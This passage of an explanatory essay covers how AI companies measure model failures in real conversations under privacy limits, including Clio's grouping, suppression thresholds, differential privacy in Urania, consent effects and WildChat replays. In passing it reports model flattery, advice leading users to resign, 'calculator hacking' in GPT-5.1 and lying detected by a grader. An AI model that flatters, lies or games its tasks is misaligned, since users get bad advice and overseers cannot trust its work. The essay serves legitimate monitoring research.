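The wording of a question can also create false reports of failure. If the question is what Claude did wrong in each conversation, and "nothing" is not an allowed answer, Claude will find a fault in all of them. Clio's instructions also favour group names that clearly describe harm, so Clio may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a group that doubles in size between March and April may have grown only because Clio drew the boundaries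 differently. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and the open-ended groups to learn what those categories contain.

### What staff cannot check

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its employees have no access to the raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Engineers might learn from a summary that Claude encouraged a group of users to resign, but they cannot rerun the conversations from that summary.

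Software could still do the replay. Clio already runs models on raw conversations in a restricted environment, so Anthropic could regenerate the replies there with a different model or system prompt and release only the failure rates. Williams and colleagues did something similar at OpenAI, where software removed identifying details before the replay and the researchers reported only aggregate results. However, a grader's mistakes are harder to find if nobody may read the replies it graded.

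Anthropic met this problem in spring 2026, when it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) design their own studies of Claude conversations. Only the Stanford study separated friction caused by users from friction caused by the model. Anthropic reports that a poorly phrased question can misclassify conversations, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. The outside groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted them.

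Anthropic also has a version of Clio for safety work that skips the minimum group sizes and can link results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff can then read conversations flagged for breaking the company's usage rules. For example, they can examine the account and original text of a user who seems to be running a spam operation. But when Claude gives bad advice to a well-meaning user, nobody has broken a usage rule, so staff may see only a summary unless the user submits the conversation as feedback. Misuse by users will therefore tend to be better documented than model faults, even if the faults are more common.

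Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Suppose the man who resigned on a chatbot's advice thanks it that evening, then opens a new chat a week later to complain. An analyst would see one happy conversation and one angry one, with nothing to connect them. If a note from an older chat had shaped the advice, the analyst could not find that chat either. Each outside study also used its own random sample, which makes it harder to identify people by combining studies but prevents researchers from following the same users across studies.

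### A failure below the minimum size

Anthropic does not publish Clio's real minimums, but suppose Clio drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a failure that affects one in 10,000 appears about 25 times. Even if Clio puts all 25 in one group, that group is too small to report. Anthropic sometimes merges small groups instead of dropping them. But in a merged group of 1,000 conversations about careers, the 25 failures would make up 2.5%, and the summary would probably not mention them.

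More common failures can also disappear when the analyst splits the data to look for a cause. Suppose a failure affects one conversation in 1,000, or 250 in the sample. To find out whether it comes from a new model, the memory feature or both together, the analyst divides the sample into four combinations of 62,500 conversations each.

| | Failures | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| New model with memory | 150 | Yes |
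| New model without memory | 60 | Yes |
| Old model with memory | 30 | No |
| Old model without memory | 10 | No |

Clio suppresses both figures for the old model, which the analyst needs as a baseline. If the total of 250 failures is public, subtraction shows that the old model failed 40 times, so the new model is clearly worse. But the analyst can't tell how those 40 failures divide between users with and without memory. Memory adds 144 failures per 100,000 conversations under the new model. Under the old model it could have added or prevented up to 64, so the analyst can only place the interaction effect, which is actually 112, between 80 and 208.

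Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover suppressed numbers by subtraction, and does not count this as a privacy violation unless it exposes someone.

A larger sample would help, but Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. It decided to do so after a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries. The laboratory identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source program. If the minimum in the example rose from 50 to 200, a failure that affects one conversation in 10,000 would reach it only in a sample of about two million conversations.

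### Formal guarantees

Clio's protections depend on models following their instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used artificial patient chats and their own local copy of Clio, and recovered private medical facts from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. They dispute that the Imperial College audit rules out such an attack. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort.

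Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Take two sets of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. An analysis *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) in *E*] + δ

A small ε means nobody can learn much from the results about whether a given conversation was included, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0, including a conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise to the numbers they publish.

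*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that does roughly what Clio does, but with such a guarantee. Urania adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and when it measures their sizes, and it skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the group's summary from the most frequent keywords. This second model never sees the conversations, so it could write a bad summary if it ignored its instructions, but it could not leak their text.

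The keywords also limit what analysts can discover. If OpenAI had used Urania to look for odd habits in ChatGPT, the word "goblin" could have appeared in a summary only if it was on the keyword list. Liu and colleagues tested several ways to build the list from the conversations, but the private methods keep only words that appear in enough conversations.

Google has since applied Urania to real users' conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a total ε of at most 0.04, and also excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. One of the 21 features of users' requests they measured was how often people discarded an image and sent nearly the same request again, which is a useful sign of dissatisfaction. But the study covered the text of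 the requests and not the images, so it cannot show whether the model made a poor image or the user asked for the wrong thing.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that evaluators in Urania's original tests preferred its summaries to ones made without privacy protection. This preference is encouraging for readability, but it does not measure how accurately Urania counts rare failures.

In the example with four groups, the interaction effect is (150 − 60) − (30 − 10) = 70 failures. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε to each count. With ε = 0.04, that standard deviation is 35 for each count and 70 for the interaction, as large as the effect itself. With ε = 1, the noise in the interaction falls to about 3, well below the chance variation of about 16 it already has. An analyst could then publish all four counts, including the two that a minimum size would suppress.

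But every further question about the same conversations adds to the total ε. Twenty questions at ε = 1 each would bring it to 20, which guarantees almost nothing, so an engineer who wants to test many possible causes will soon use up the privacy budget. Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation rather than one person. If someone has 100 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 for each adds up to 4, so a result could be up to 55 times as likely with that person's data as without it.

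### Whose conversations a company may study

Privacy rules also determine which conversations enter a sample. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT replay excluded people who had not consented, as well as OpenAI employees, API customers and Codex users. The outside studies of Claude covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but no business or API customers, and the Claude Code study was further limited to users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

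| Rule | Conversations it removes | Effect on the search for a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to model improvement | Those of people who declined, perhaps because they discuss sensitive matters | Failures in sensitive conversations look rarer |
| No Temporary Chats | Those that people chose not to save | The same, and probably stronger |
| No business or API customers | Those that run under other companies' system prompts | Little variation remains from which to estimate the system prompt's effect |
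| No account identifiers | None, but the links between one user's chats are lost | A user who is prone to failures looks like several unlucky ones |
| Longer storage of rated chats | Older conversations that nobody rated | Long-term trends describe only people who give ratings |

Changes in who consents can distort a comparison over time, even if the company applies the same consent rule throughout. Suppose conversations about personal troubles make up 20% of a sample and fail 4% of the time, while the rest fail 0.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.2%. After a news story about leaked chats, half of the people with personal troubles withdraw their consent. Their share of the sample falls to 11% and the measured failure rate to 0.9%, although the model has not changed. If the company had released a new model that month, the new model would have appeared to cut failures by a quarter.

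Replaying the same conversations with both models would avoid this mistake, but it would not show how either model performs for the people who withdrew. A new model that had improved only for those people would look no better than the old one.

Storage periods limit how far back a comparison can go. Under terms introduced in autumn 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users let it train on them and for 30 days otherwise. That year, OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. An engineer comparing this year's users with last year's should apply last year's restrictions to both samples. Otherwise, a difference between users who consent and users who do not could look like a change in the model.

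### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside the companies can avoid these rules by using conversations that people have agreed to make public. WildChat contains a million of them, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace private data in their replay. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of its conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

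Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This is accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, but not to decide between two similar models.

Outside researchers also cannot see the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect misaligned behaviour such as lying. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase was not statistically significant.

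Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test with five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in ChatGPT, even though the conversations predate that model by more than a year. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most connected with tools and longer tasks as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so the data are also a poor guide to failures that develop slowly.

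WildChat's great advantage is that anyone can give the same conversations to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with simulated users, the two methods put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies and may have favoured its own family. Sheahan and Carroll also tried another OpenAI model as the judge, but that cannot rule out this bias. They ran the models through APIs, so the comparison also leaves out most of the product layer.

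### Duties to keep and report records

Courts can override a company's deletion rules. In *The New York Times* v. OpenAI, a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT records that it would normally have deleted. That general duty ended in September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the news publishers suing it 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

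Part of that dispute is about whether users steered the model. OpenAI had accused the *Times* of using deceptive prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles, and the publishers wanted ordinary users' conversations to rebut this. If ChatGPT also reproduces articles for users who are not trying to make it do so, deceptive prompts cannot be the whole explanation. A large sample of ordinary conversations is much better evidence for testing this than examples chosen by either side.

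Newer laws require companies to report some failures themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to state a cause. The definition centres on catastrophic risks and on deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, so the flattery in GPT-4o would not have qualified.

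The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to one person's health. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Article 55 does not mention causes, but the Act's voluntary code of practice calls for a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. A company that had kept only summaries of large groups could not supply those inputs.
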